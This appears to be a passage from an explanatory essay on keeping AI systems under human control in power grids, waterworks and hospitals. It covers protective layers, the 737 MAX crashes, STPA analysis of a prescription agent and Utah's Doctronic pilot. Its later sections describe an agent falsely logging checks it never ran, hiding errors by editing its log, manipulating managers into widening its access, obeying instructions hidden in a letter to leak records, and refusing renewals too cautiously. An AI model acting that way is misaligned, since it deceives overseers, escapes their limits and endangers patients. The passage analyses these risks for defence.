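A pharmacist who searches an agent's log the next morning can still put many of its mistakes right. Nobody could supervise a power line that way. If a tree falls against a high-voltage line, a huge current flows to earth, and something has to disconnect the line before the fault damages equipment or destabilises nearby power stations. A device called a protective relay measures the current, recognises the fault and sends a signal that opens a circuit breaker. On a North American grid, where the current completes 60 cycles a second, the whole sequence can take about five cycles:

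$$\frac{5}{60} \text{ s} \approx 0.08 \text{ s}$$

A person takes about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so people are too slow to approve each disconnection.

People control relays through their settings. Engineers decide in advance how much current counts as a fault, how long the relay waits, and which other relay takes over if the first one fails. The relay then acts in a fraction of a second, without waiting for a person. Afterward, operators in a control room see which lines have gone out and decide when to reconnect them.

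Settings only cover what the engineers foresaw, and supervision only works if the operators can see what is happening. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at an Ohio utility failed without its operators noticing, and for more than an hour they didn't realise how many lines they were losing. They could have cut demand during the first hour, but they didn't know they needed to. Relays then disconnected overloaded lines, as their settings required, which pushed more power onto the remaining ones. The final collapse took about seven minutes, too fast for the operators to respond, and left some 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity.

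AI could put more decisions into that second category. *SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 226 sources on AI and infrastructure security, describes a "speed-oversight gap", in which a system acts faster than people can monitor, check and approve its decisions. The operators then keep their formal authority but have little real control.

### How a separate protective layer works

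Besides choosing good settings for their main control system, industrial plants install a second, much simpler system that can override it. For example, a waterworks might let an AI decide how much sodium hydroxide to add to the water. The chemical makes water less acidic, which protects the pipes, but too much of it burns people.

1. The AI reads the flow, temperature and acidity of the incoming water and requests a pump speed.
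2. An ordinary controller accepts the request only if it falls within a range that engineers have fixed. Otherwise it holds the pump at the edge of the range and raises an alarm.
3. Further along the pipe, a separate sensor measures the pH of the treated water, a scale on which higher numbers mean less acid. Neither the AI nor the controller uses this sensor.
4. If the pH stays above 9.5 for ten seconds, a simple switching device cuts the power to the pump.
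5. The pump stays off until an operator has tested the water and turned a key beside it. Nobody can reset it over the network.

Engineers call the last three steps a safety instrumented system. The system responds only to the state of the water, so it works whether the AI made a mistake, an attacker took over the AI or a valve stuck. Because it has only one rule and one sensor, engineers can also test it far more thoroughly than they could test the AI.

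The benefit depends on the two systems failing separately. Suppose the AI and its controller produce a dangerous dose once a year, and the protective layer fails one time in a hundred when the plant needs it. A dangerous dose then reaches customers about once in 100 years. Now suppose the plant saves money by using one pH sensor for both systems, and a fault in that sensor causes 5% of the dangerous doses. The protective layer misses all of those, so the share that gets through is

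$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.06$$

or about one dangerous dose every 17 years. The shared sensor has made the plant six times as dangerous, although neither system has become less reliable in any other way.

The protective layer also needs regular tests, because it may sit unused for years and nobody will notice if it breaks. If hidden faults occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and staff test the device every $T$ years, the chance that it is broken when needed averages roughly $\lambda T/2$. At 0.02 faults per year, testing every year gives the 1% in the example, and testing every five years gives 5%.

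The protective layer also has to be out of an attacker's reach. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. They accidentally tripped the controllers, which shut the plant down safely. If an AI agent can reach its own protective layer over the network, the layer doesn't count as separate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had no such layer between one faulty sensor and the aircraft's tail. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which used fixed rules rather than AI, to push the nose back down.

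MCAS measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, using only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the sensor reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still too high.

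On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They landed safely after cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor, but didn't record this step in the maintenance log.

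Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure that includes cutting this power. An Ethiopian Airlines crew cut it on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently restored the power to use the electric switches again. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

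Of the four conditions for a reviewer, the pilots fully had only authority. Nobody disputed that they were in command.

The pilots lacked knowledge of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manual. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, and the FAA had left it out of the report that determined pilots' training. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of these aircraft, because the software made it depend on an optional display.

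The crews also had too little time. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The same faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the crews had to work out which ones mattered while the nose kept dropping. The Ethiopian crew couldn't intervene in practice, because the emergency procedure left them with a wheel they couldn't turn.

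MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, but this limit reset each time, so a few activations could drive the stabiliser to the end of its travel. Limiting each action doesn't limit the total effect when a system can repeat the action.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and required several changes. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. The alert works on every aircraft, and pilots practise the failure in a simulator. The extra training is useful, but the software changes matter more because a surprised crew no longer has to diagnose the fault within seconds.

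When two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly safely without it. A system that has to keep running would need a third sensor or another way to decide which reading to believe.

### How much do control rooms use AI?

Power companies mostly use AI for work that leaves people time to think. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of surveyed utilities used AI to forecast energy demand and 53% used it to monitor equipment and predict when it would need maintenance. Operators can compare a forecast for tomorrow afternoon with actual demand and bring in more generation if the forecast was too low. According to Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations*, real-time control by AI alone remains limited because of security, regulatory and operational risks.

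Grid operators describe their own use of AI in similar terms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its operators. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a private meeting of some 70 executives and engineers from utilities, grid operators and technology companies. The participants agreed that the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and operators work faster, not to replace them.

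AI agents are nevertheless already in use in the control room. The California grid operator CAISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipout of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Analysts have to check that the grid can do without each piece. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that this takes them about 40 hours for each day of outages, or around three and a half minutes per request. Each night, AI agents now analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. The analysts then see the evidence and make the final decision.

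Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the agents, and he gives no figures on how often they miss a dangerous request or how often analysts overrule them. The arrangement still has an advantage over approving actions on a live grid, because the agents finish their analysis before anyone switches anything off. But if the analysts start skipping the three and a half minutes, they will be like the pharmacist who approves every dose without reading it.

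Khuhro also describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on agents that test their own recommendations by running conventional power-flow calculations. This check is useful because it relies on the physics of the grid rather than patterns in text, but it isn't a separate protective layer if the agent chooses the inputs. The laboratory warned that language models may ignore instructions and invent types of data that don't exist, and that stale data could lead to cascading failures.

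Some AI is already closer to the machinery. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that critical infrastructure increasingly includes embodied AI, which acts through physical machines, for tasks such as monitoring. Some modern industrial controllers also run small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Because each of these models does one narrow job, it is easier to test and restrict than an agent built on a language model. None of these sources measures how many water utilities use AI in their control rooms, so the evidence that people still make the decisions comes mostly from the electricity sector.

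### What are operators advised to do?

CISA, the American cyber security agency, wrote its guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

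The guidance warns that when AI directly influences a process, trouble can escalate before operators notice. It therefore recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other points at which the system has to stop for a person. For example, a waterworks might let the AI adjust the pump by itself within a narrow band and require a person's approval for any adjustment outside it.

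If the AI's results fall below a set standard, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills this requires, and suggests training them to check the AI against vibration, temperature or voltage readings and even their own senses. It also advises operators to:

- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent way into the plant's network;
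- record the AI's actions under an identity of its own, separate from those of people and other machines;
- get the vendor's agreement that the operator can switch AI features off.

The document's guidance is all voluntary, and the agencies admit that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing better than industrial plants. The document mentions safety instrumented systems only briefly, although a plant that uses AI to control a dangerous process probably needs such a system more than another approval step.

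Thapa and colleagues explain that such advice often isn't put into practice in the control room because a principle such as "human oversight" doesn't specify who should isolate a faulty model, what evidence they need or how they return to the old procedure while the plant keeps running. The review recommends "bounded deployment", which means limiting what an AI may do, what it can connect to and how much damage it could cause, and keeping a way to undo its actions.

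It also proposes that operators judge safety by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until they have contained it, rather than by how quickly a detector finds a fault. At the invented waterworks, an alarm might sound after one minute. The operator then takes five minutes to confirm that it is real, ten to reach a supervisor, two to stop the pump and five to check that the pH is falling, for a total of 23 minutes. A detector twice as fast would save only 30 seconds. Letting the operator stop the pump without asking a supervisor would save ten minutes, and the separate switch needs only ten seconds after the pH crosses its limit.

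The review's evidence is uneven. It classified 157 sources as relevant to new attack and defence capabilities but only 40 as relevant to who keeps control, and these are counts of publications, not accidents. The review also warns that AI protection systems could make a disturbance worse if neighbouring systems reinforce each other's reactions. Conventional relays contributed to something similar in the 2003 blackout, but the review acknowledges that there is little evidence of AI doing so.

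Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried about where adoption is heading. In *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, they argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would increase dependence on it and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created a cyber security problem that they still struggle with.

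The control-room evidence partly supports the argument made by Pendleton and colleagues. Operators at CAISO and ERCOT still make the decisions, roughly as the agencies advise, but that may reflect caution about a new technology more than a lasting commitment. If a utility cuts its analysts after several years without a serious mistake, it could slip into passive loss of control. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before then because adding them later could be too expensive. For instance, if a waterworks installs a separate pH switch now, it won't have to stop a pump to fit one later, when its staff may no longer be able to run the pump by hand.

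### What can hospitals copy?

Hospitals have less reason than power companies to let AI act alone. A relay on the power grid has to act in a tenth of a second, but a repeat prescription can usually wait an hour or two. Approving every renewal is hard because there are so many, not because they are urgent. A hospital can therefore hold all of an AI agent's renewals for two hours before they reach the pharmacy. The delay doesn't harm patients who still have a week's supply, and it gives the duty pharmacist two hours to stop the renewals completely.

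Hard limits transfer well to hospitals, which already use them in infusion pumps. These pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. Pharmacists load the pump with a list of drugs and the soft and hard limits for each. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but not a hard one. If she enters 50 instead of 5.0, and 50 is above the hard limit, the pump won't start. The hard limit would also stop an AI from setting a rate above it, as long as the AI couldn't change the list.

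These limits miss subtler errors. They have to be wide enough for the patients who need the highest doses, so they may block a tenfold overdose but allow a dose that is 50% too high for a frail woman. On many pumps, nurses can also give a drug without using the drug list, for example when the drug isn't on it. An AI connected to a pump shouldn't be able to do this.

As with MCAS, repeated actions in a hospital can add up to harm even when each one is small. Pumps that let patients give themselves morphine can limit the total over several hours as well as each dose. A hospital would need a similar limit on the total if it ever let its prescription agent raise doses by itself. Even with a limit of 10% per monthly renewal, twelve increases would more than triple the dose ($1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$).

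The prescription agent could also have an equivalent of the pH switch. The pharmacy's dispensing software could look up the patient's kidney function and block any dose above the maximum for that level of function. To be an independent check, the software would have to get the result directly from the laboratory and reject results older than, say, six months. If it relied on the agent's summary, both would accept the same fourteen-month-old blood test.

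Hospitals would find it much harder to copy what happens after the protective layer activates. The waterworks has a safe state, a condition it can stay in without hurting anyone while staff find the fault. The pump stops, and the treated water in storage may last for hours. Many medical treatments have no comparable safe state.

| System | What a protective layer can do | What happens if the system simply stops |
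|---|---|---|
| Faulty power line | Open the breaker | Some customers may lose power |
| Caustic dosing at a waterworks | Stop the pump | Little at first, while stored water lasts |
| MCAS | Switch it off | Pilots fly without it |
| Morphine pump | Stop and sound an alarm | The patient may be in pain |
| Pump with a drug that keeps blood pressure up | Hold the last safe rate and call a nurse | The patient may die within minutes |
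| Ventilator | Switch to a simple backup rhythm | The patient may die within minutes |
| Prescription agent | Extend the last approved prescription for a few days | Depends on the drug |

In this respect a hospital is more like an aircraft than a waterworks. The FAA could require MCAS to switch itself off because the aircraft can fly without it, but nobody would design an autopilot so that a fault shut down the engines. Hospitals similarly have to separate a system's AI from the treatment it helps deliver, so that the AI can stop without interrupting treatment that must continue.

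Automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes using a glucose sensor, without anyone's approval. If the sensor fails, the pump returns to a basic rate that the patient and clinician set beforehand. It keeps running rather than shutting off because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin.

The prescription agent needs a similar default for each drug. A short automatic extension suits low-risk drugs when the agent has crashed. But it is wrong if the protective layer stepped in because the patient's kidneys are failing, since the old dose is then dangerous. A formal hazard analysis can help the medicines committee choose these defaults in advance. For some patients, neither continuing nor stopping the drug is safe, and the protective layer can only call for help, so a clinician has to be close enough to arrive in time.

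## How can a hospital decide what an AI may do without approval?

A hospital can let an AI agent act without approval if a mistake would do little harm, or if someone would notice and undo it in time. To apply this test, the hospital's medicines committee can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, to help find the actions that could hurt patients. A framework from Apollo Research can help the committee limit the agent's access to what the task needs.

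### Finding the unsafe actions

In the first of STPA's four steps, the committee names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. Barrett and colleagues describe losses as outcomes in the real world and hazards as states of the system. For the prescription agent, one loss is that a drug injures a patient, and another is that a patient is harmed because she has run out of a drug. A hazard for the first loss is that a patient holds a valid prescription for a drug that has become unsafe for her. She may never take it, but the hospital should not rely on that when it can prevent the hazard.

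The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and how they find out what is happening. A table is enough for a single agent.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Update the software | Error reports from hospitals |
| Medicines committee | Set the drug list, set the limits | Monthly audit |
| Duty pharmacist | Hold a renewal, halt the agent | The agent's log, calls from pharmacies |
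| Doctor or pharmacist who reviews doses | Approve or refuse a dose change | The patient's record, the agent's reasons |
| Agent | Renew a drug, propose a dose change, hand over a case | Drug list, blood tests, records of collected tablets |

If a woman stops taking her tablets because they make her dizzy but keeps collecting them, the agent cannot detect this from anything in the last column.

In the third step, the committee takes each control action and looks for four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it when the patient needs it, someone gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The fourth step is to look for causes. These may lie in the controller's goals, its feedback, delays, or its picture of the patient, which engineers call the process model. Here are the last two steps for one action, renewing a drug at the same dose:

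| Type | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't renew an epilepsy drug before the patient runs out | Feedback: the interaction checker is down, and the agent waits for it | A case still open three days before the tablets run out goes to a pharmacist |
| Wrongly given | The agent renews a blood-pressure tablet that can harm a fetus, and the patient is pregnant | Picture of the patient: only her midwife's records show the pregnancy | The agent asks about pregnancy before renewing any such drug |
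| Given at the wrong time | The agent renews a blood thinner a day before a kidney test comes back | Delay: the laboratory takes a day, and the agent can't see pending tests | The agent waits for any relevant test that is pending |
| Continued too long | The agent keeps renewing a second anti-clotting drug for years after a heart operation, although the cardiologist meant it for 12 months | Goal: the agent's task is to prevent gaps in supply, and nobody gave it an end date | Every temporary drug has an end date that the agent can't extend |

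Nothing has broken in the last three rows, so a search for software faults would have missed them. The table also shows a conflict between two rules. If the kidney test is still pending when the tablets are about to run out, one rule makes the agent wait and the other requires someone to act. The committee can settle this in advance, for example by having a pharmacist decide whether to extend the prescription for three days.

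The same four types apply to people. A pharmacist can halt the agent too late, or restart it before anyone has found the fault. The control structure contains nine control actions, so the committee has 36 combinations to consider. At ten minutes each, the review takes six hours, which even a small hospital can manage.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these events is, so the committee still has to judge which ones to deal with first. The committee will also find only the events its members think of. Senior doctors may not know that the interaction checker goes down most Sunday nights, so it helps to include a pharmacy technician and someone from the IT department.

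### Cutting the agent's access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research focus on three things outside the AI model that people can change today: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

The deployment context is what people use the AI for and where. The hospital has to decide whether this is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. Prescribing is high-stakes, but the same language model could draft car-park notices without much concern. A failure could spread if, for example, an agent wrongly marks a heart drug as stopped, a second agent copies the error into the discharge letter, and the patient's family doctor then removes the drug from her own records. Xie and colleagues found that writers on health care worry about such cascades partly because investigators may be unable to trace the harm to one component.

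An agent's affordances are the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it for affecting the world, and its permissions are its authorisations to use them. A hospital can easily withhold a permission but leave the affordance in place. If only a sentence in the agent's instructions keeps it out of psychiatric notes, the agent can still open them. OpenAI's agent got past stronger barriers than an instruction on the Medicare portal.

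Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether the task needs each tool, working out everything else the tool would let the AI do, and then granting only as much authority as the task requires. The last step is an old rule in computer security called the principle of least privilege.

| Tool | Does the task need it? | What else does it make possible? | Least authority that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
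| Reading the health record | Yes, parts of it | Reading psychiatric notes or a colleague's file | Drugs, allergies, diagnoses and recent tests of patients due for renewal |
| Writing prescriptions | Yes | Starting, stopping or changing drugs | Renewing a listed drug at the same dose for up to 90 days |
| Messaging patients | Yes, for questions and reminders | Giving advice, or rewording a question until the answer permits a renewal | Fixed texts and fixed questions |
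| Browsing the web | No, if the hospital supplies an interaction database | Sending out patient data, reading hidden instructions | None |
| Editing its own log and settings | No | Hiding errors, lifting limits | None |

The committee should also look at the tools in combination. Reading referral letters and sending messages are each fairly harmless alone. But if an agent can do both, an outsider could hide an instruction in a letter that makes the agent send him a patient's records. Limiting the agent to prewritten texts, sent only to the phone number on file, would prevent this even if nobody recognised the letter as malicious.

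### Act alone, act and be reviewed, or ask first

Many writers want approval for important actions and none for routine ones. Xie and colleagues call this tiered autonomy, and Dinc and Ardic want explicit human approval for high-impact decisions. The hard part is deciding what counts as high-impact. Clinical risk alone isn't enough, because a dangerous order that someone can cancel for the next two hours is less worrying than one that takes effect at once. A grid can take both into account:

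| | Staff can undo it before it does harm | Staff can't reliably undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower clinical risk** | Act alone | Act and be reviewed |
| **Higher clinical risk** | Act and be reviewed | Ask first |

Six of the agent's possible tasks fit into it like this:

| Task | Risk | Can staff undo it in time? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an overdue blood test to the clinic's to-do list | Lower | Yes | Act alone |
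| Renew hay-fever tablets at the same dose | Lower | Yes | Act alone |
| Send a patient a standard reminder about a test | Lower | No, she may read it at once | Act and be reviewed |
| Renew a blood-pressure tablet at the same dose, with a two-hour hold | Higher | Yes, during the hold | Act and be reviewed |
| Change the dose of a blood thinner | Higher | No, a wrong dose may cause a bleed before anyone notices | Ask first |
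| Stop an epilepsy drug that looks like a duplicate | Higher | No, the first sign may be a seizure | Ask first |

Review serves a different purpose in each of the two middle cases. Nobody can unsend a reminder, so a pharmacist who reads the messages afterwards can only improve future ones. With the blood-pressure tablet, she has to review the renewal before the two hours are up. If nobody is on duty at night, that level isn't available, and the renewal has to wait until morning.

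Staff could cancel either a renewal or a dose change during a hold, but if the pharmacist is busy and doesn't look, the order goes out anyway. A dose change is riskier in that case because the dose is new to the patient, whereas a renewal repeats one she has been taking for years. The committee should ask what the agent will do if nobody responds, and require approval where that would be dangerous.

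The rules from the STPA table then move individual cases to a stricter level of approval. Renewing a blood-pressure tablet normally needs only a review during the hold, but if the patient says she is pregnant, the agent has to ask for approval before renewing it.

The grid saves time, though less than managers may hope. Suppose the agent handles 300 cases a day. It acts alone in 150, of which a pharmacist samples 15. She reviews 130 others and has to approve the last 20. At four minutes each,

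$$(15 + 130 + 20) \times 4 \text{ minutes} = 660 \text{ minutes}$$

or 11 hours, compared with 20 hours for checking everything. That is still more than one full-time pharmacist.

### Utah's pilot with Doctronic

Utah has the best-documented attempt to give a prescribing AI more autonomy in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's system should work. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with data from Surescripts, a network for electronic prescriptions, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and monitoring tests. Complex or contradictory cases also go to a physician,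 and the patient or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician | Level in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Ask first |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Act and be reviewed |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Act alone |

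Press accounts differ on how prescriptions would be reviewed. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, both citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

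It matters a lot whether physicians review 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per class. The agreement covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Most of those patients would probably be taking common drugs, and physicians might never see a renewal of a rarer one before the system began sending it by itself. With 250 prescriptions per class, they would at least see many for anti-clotting drugs.

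Even a perfect record in the first phase would be weak evidence about rare errors. If physicians check one renewal for each of 250 patients and find no serious error, the true error rate $p$ could still plausibly be as high as the solution of

$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 1.2\%$$

At that rate, a hospital with 300 renewals a day would have three or four serious errors daily. If there were no serious errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, or roughly five errors a week.

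The drug list departs most from the grid. The original list includes vitamin D and hay-fever tablets, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left out all injectables for safety. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay. But under the agreement, the remaining drugs all move through the phases together. A hospital that used the grid could let an agent renew vitamin D without approval after a few months, while still requiring a person's approval for flecainide indefinitely.

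The agreement also names benchmarks but doesn't set the scores that would justify moving past the first phase. In that phase, Doctronic has to report how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only the second measure has much to do with safety.

### Results and criticism so far

The pilot is meant to test letting Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without a physician's approval, but in October 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). The results therefore show how often Doctronic's physicians agree with its AI, but not what happens when nobody checks it.

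Doctronic's physicians agreed with the AI on 91% of the renewals it recommended, but the company also reports a higher figure. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. So the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. However, a second opinion on disputed cases alone can only raise the agreement rate. Doctronic would also need someone to recheck a sample of the renewals that the first physician approved, since she may have missed something there too.

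The AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases. When it passed a case on for clinical reasons, physicians thought it was right 69% of the time and too cautious the other 31%.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses against users who tried to trick the system, though the state believed its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It has since started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

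The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made the strongest criticism, asking the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had heard about the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, for example, someone has to judge whether the drug caused it.

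The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still checking every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. These are good reasons not to suspend the first phase, but they don't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients would get renewals that no physician had looked at. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

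Doctronic argues in its defence that doctors often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient. If so, a system that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than current practice, even if it falls short of the board's ideal. But the AI has less information if it can't read the patient's existing health record. In STPA terms, the controller's picture of the patient would then lack last month's kidney test if the patient had forgotten it. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the record, it compared the advantages with the information that American doctors usually have when they renew a drug.

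State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a clinician merely for being named on a renewal. Patients can still sue, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI.

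### Permissions tend to grow

A hospital will come under pressure to loosen whatever limits it first sets. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push AI into higher-stakes work with wider access. The limits may also loosen without any decision by the hospital. In one survey, most of the officials responsible said that staff already used AI tools without formal approval.

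Some of this pressure is visible in Utah. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to cases where physicians found it too cautious. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once the system has proved safe. Within a year of Doctronic's launch, the state had let another company's AI write first-time prescriptions, though only for acne creams.

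A looser setting will let through some requests that the AI was right to decline, as well as some that it was too cautious about. If the published rates held for all the cases that the AI declined, 1,000 requests would include about 193 of the first kind and 87 of the second. Doctronic would have to show how many of each the new setting lets through.

Utah has also resisted the pressure. The pilot was still in its first phase after at least nine months, and the state has removed drugs from the list as well as considered new ones. August AI, the second company approved for renewals, needs the regulators' written consent before it reduces human oversight. Nolla met with the licensing board before its launch, and a physician the board chose oversees its reviews.

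A hospital can borrow these checks and add an expiry date to each permission. If permissions lapse after six months unless the medicines committee renews them, the agent loses authority rather than gaining it when nobody is paying attention. Before it sees the results, the committee should write down the numbers that would justify giving the agent more freedom. It should also redo the relevant rows of the STPA table for every new drug or tool, and set triggers for taking permissions back. Dinc and Ardic suggest watching how often clinicians override an agent and whether it behaves abnormally, and either could serve as a trigger.

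### Small safe steps can add up

The grid sorts actions one at a time, but harm can come from a sequence. Suppose the agent may book overdue blood tests without approval, and the clinic's software removes the "test overdue" warning as soon as a test is booked. The agent may also renew any drug that has no warning. In January it books a patient's kidney test for March, which removes the warning, and then renews her tablets. She misses the appointment, so in March the agent books another test and renews the tablets again. The rules allow every step, but she keeps getting the tablets without anyone having checked her kidneys.

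The committee can't examine every sequence of actions, because ten permitted actions allow 100,000 possible sequences of five. STPA helps more than the grid here because a hazard is a state, and the hospital can test for a state without knowing how the agent reached it. An independent kidney check in the pharmacy's software would stop these renewals regardless of which warnings appear on the screen. Utah similarly limits the number of renewals before the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

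Deciding what an AI may do without approval is harder when a hospital uses several agents, which Barrett and colleagues' analysis doesn't yet cover. Xie and colleagues found that writers mostly recommend tamper-proof logs and testing the agents together in simulation. Until better methods exist, a hospital could let only one agent write to the drug list and have the others send it requests.

### Do tight limits waste the benefit?

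Strict limits can hurt patients too. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Doctronic has an obvious interest in these figures, and a renewal tool would remove only part of that difficulty. Still, according to the company's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors. A patient there whom the AI turns down may wait weeks for an appointment.

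STPA also treats a failure to act as a possible hazard, because a committee that lists only the dangers of renewing a prescription will always choose tighter limits. If the committee also counts patients who run out of tablets, it can see when a limit does more harm than it prevents, and relax that limit. A week without a cholesterol tablet hardly matters, and neither does one unnecessary renewal, so the agent might as well renew it without approval. For an epilepsy drug, both errors are serious, so the hospital needs a pharmacist who responds quickly to renewal requests.

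The hospital also shouldn't give up safety for a benefit it hasn't measured. It could record how many patients run out of tablets in the three months before the agent starts, then compare that with the number in the first three months after.

### What if the agent's goals are wrong?

Barrett and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. They also don't use it to judge whether anyone should build or deploy more capable systems, and they have no evidence that it would work for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

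The STPA table treats a bad goal as one cause among several, such as a missing end date, and assumes that people can find and correct it. This leaves a gap because an agent that concealed its goals could corrupt the analysis. It might log "kidney result checked" without checking, and the pharmacist's feedback would then look perfect.

A hospital can take two precautions without knowing the agent's goals. It can get its most important feedback from systems that the agent can't write to, such as the laboratory's own database. It can also limit what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll system can't misuse it. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved alignment, so these precautions would still be worth having.

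Limits on an agent's access work only as long as the agent can't get around them. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed people into granting more access. For example, an agent might attach a note to every delayed case blaming the delay on its lack of access to the full record. The notes may be accurate, and after a few hundred, a tired manager may agree to grant that access. The hospital can let the agent report which cases it couldn't finish but have a pharmacist investigate the reasons, so that the committee doesn't decide on the agent's account alone.

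## Could failures in critical institutions add up to a loss of control that cannot be reversed?

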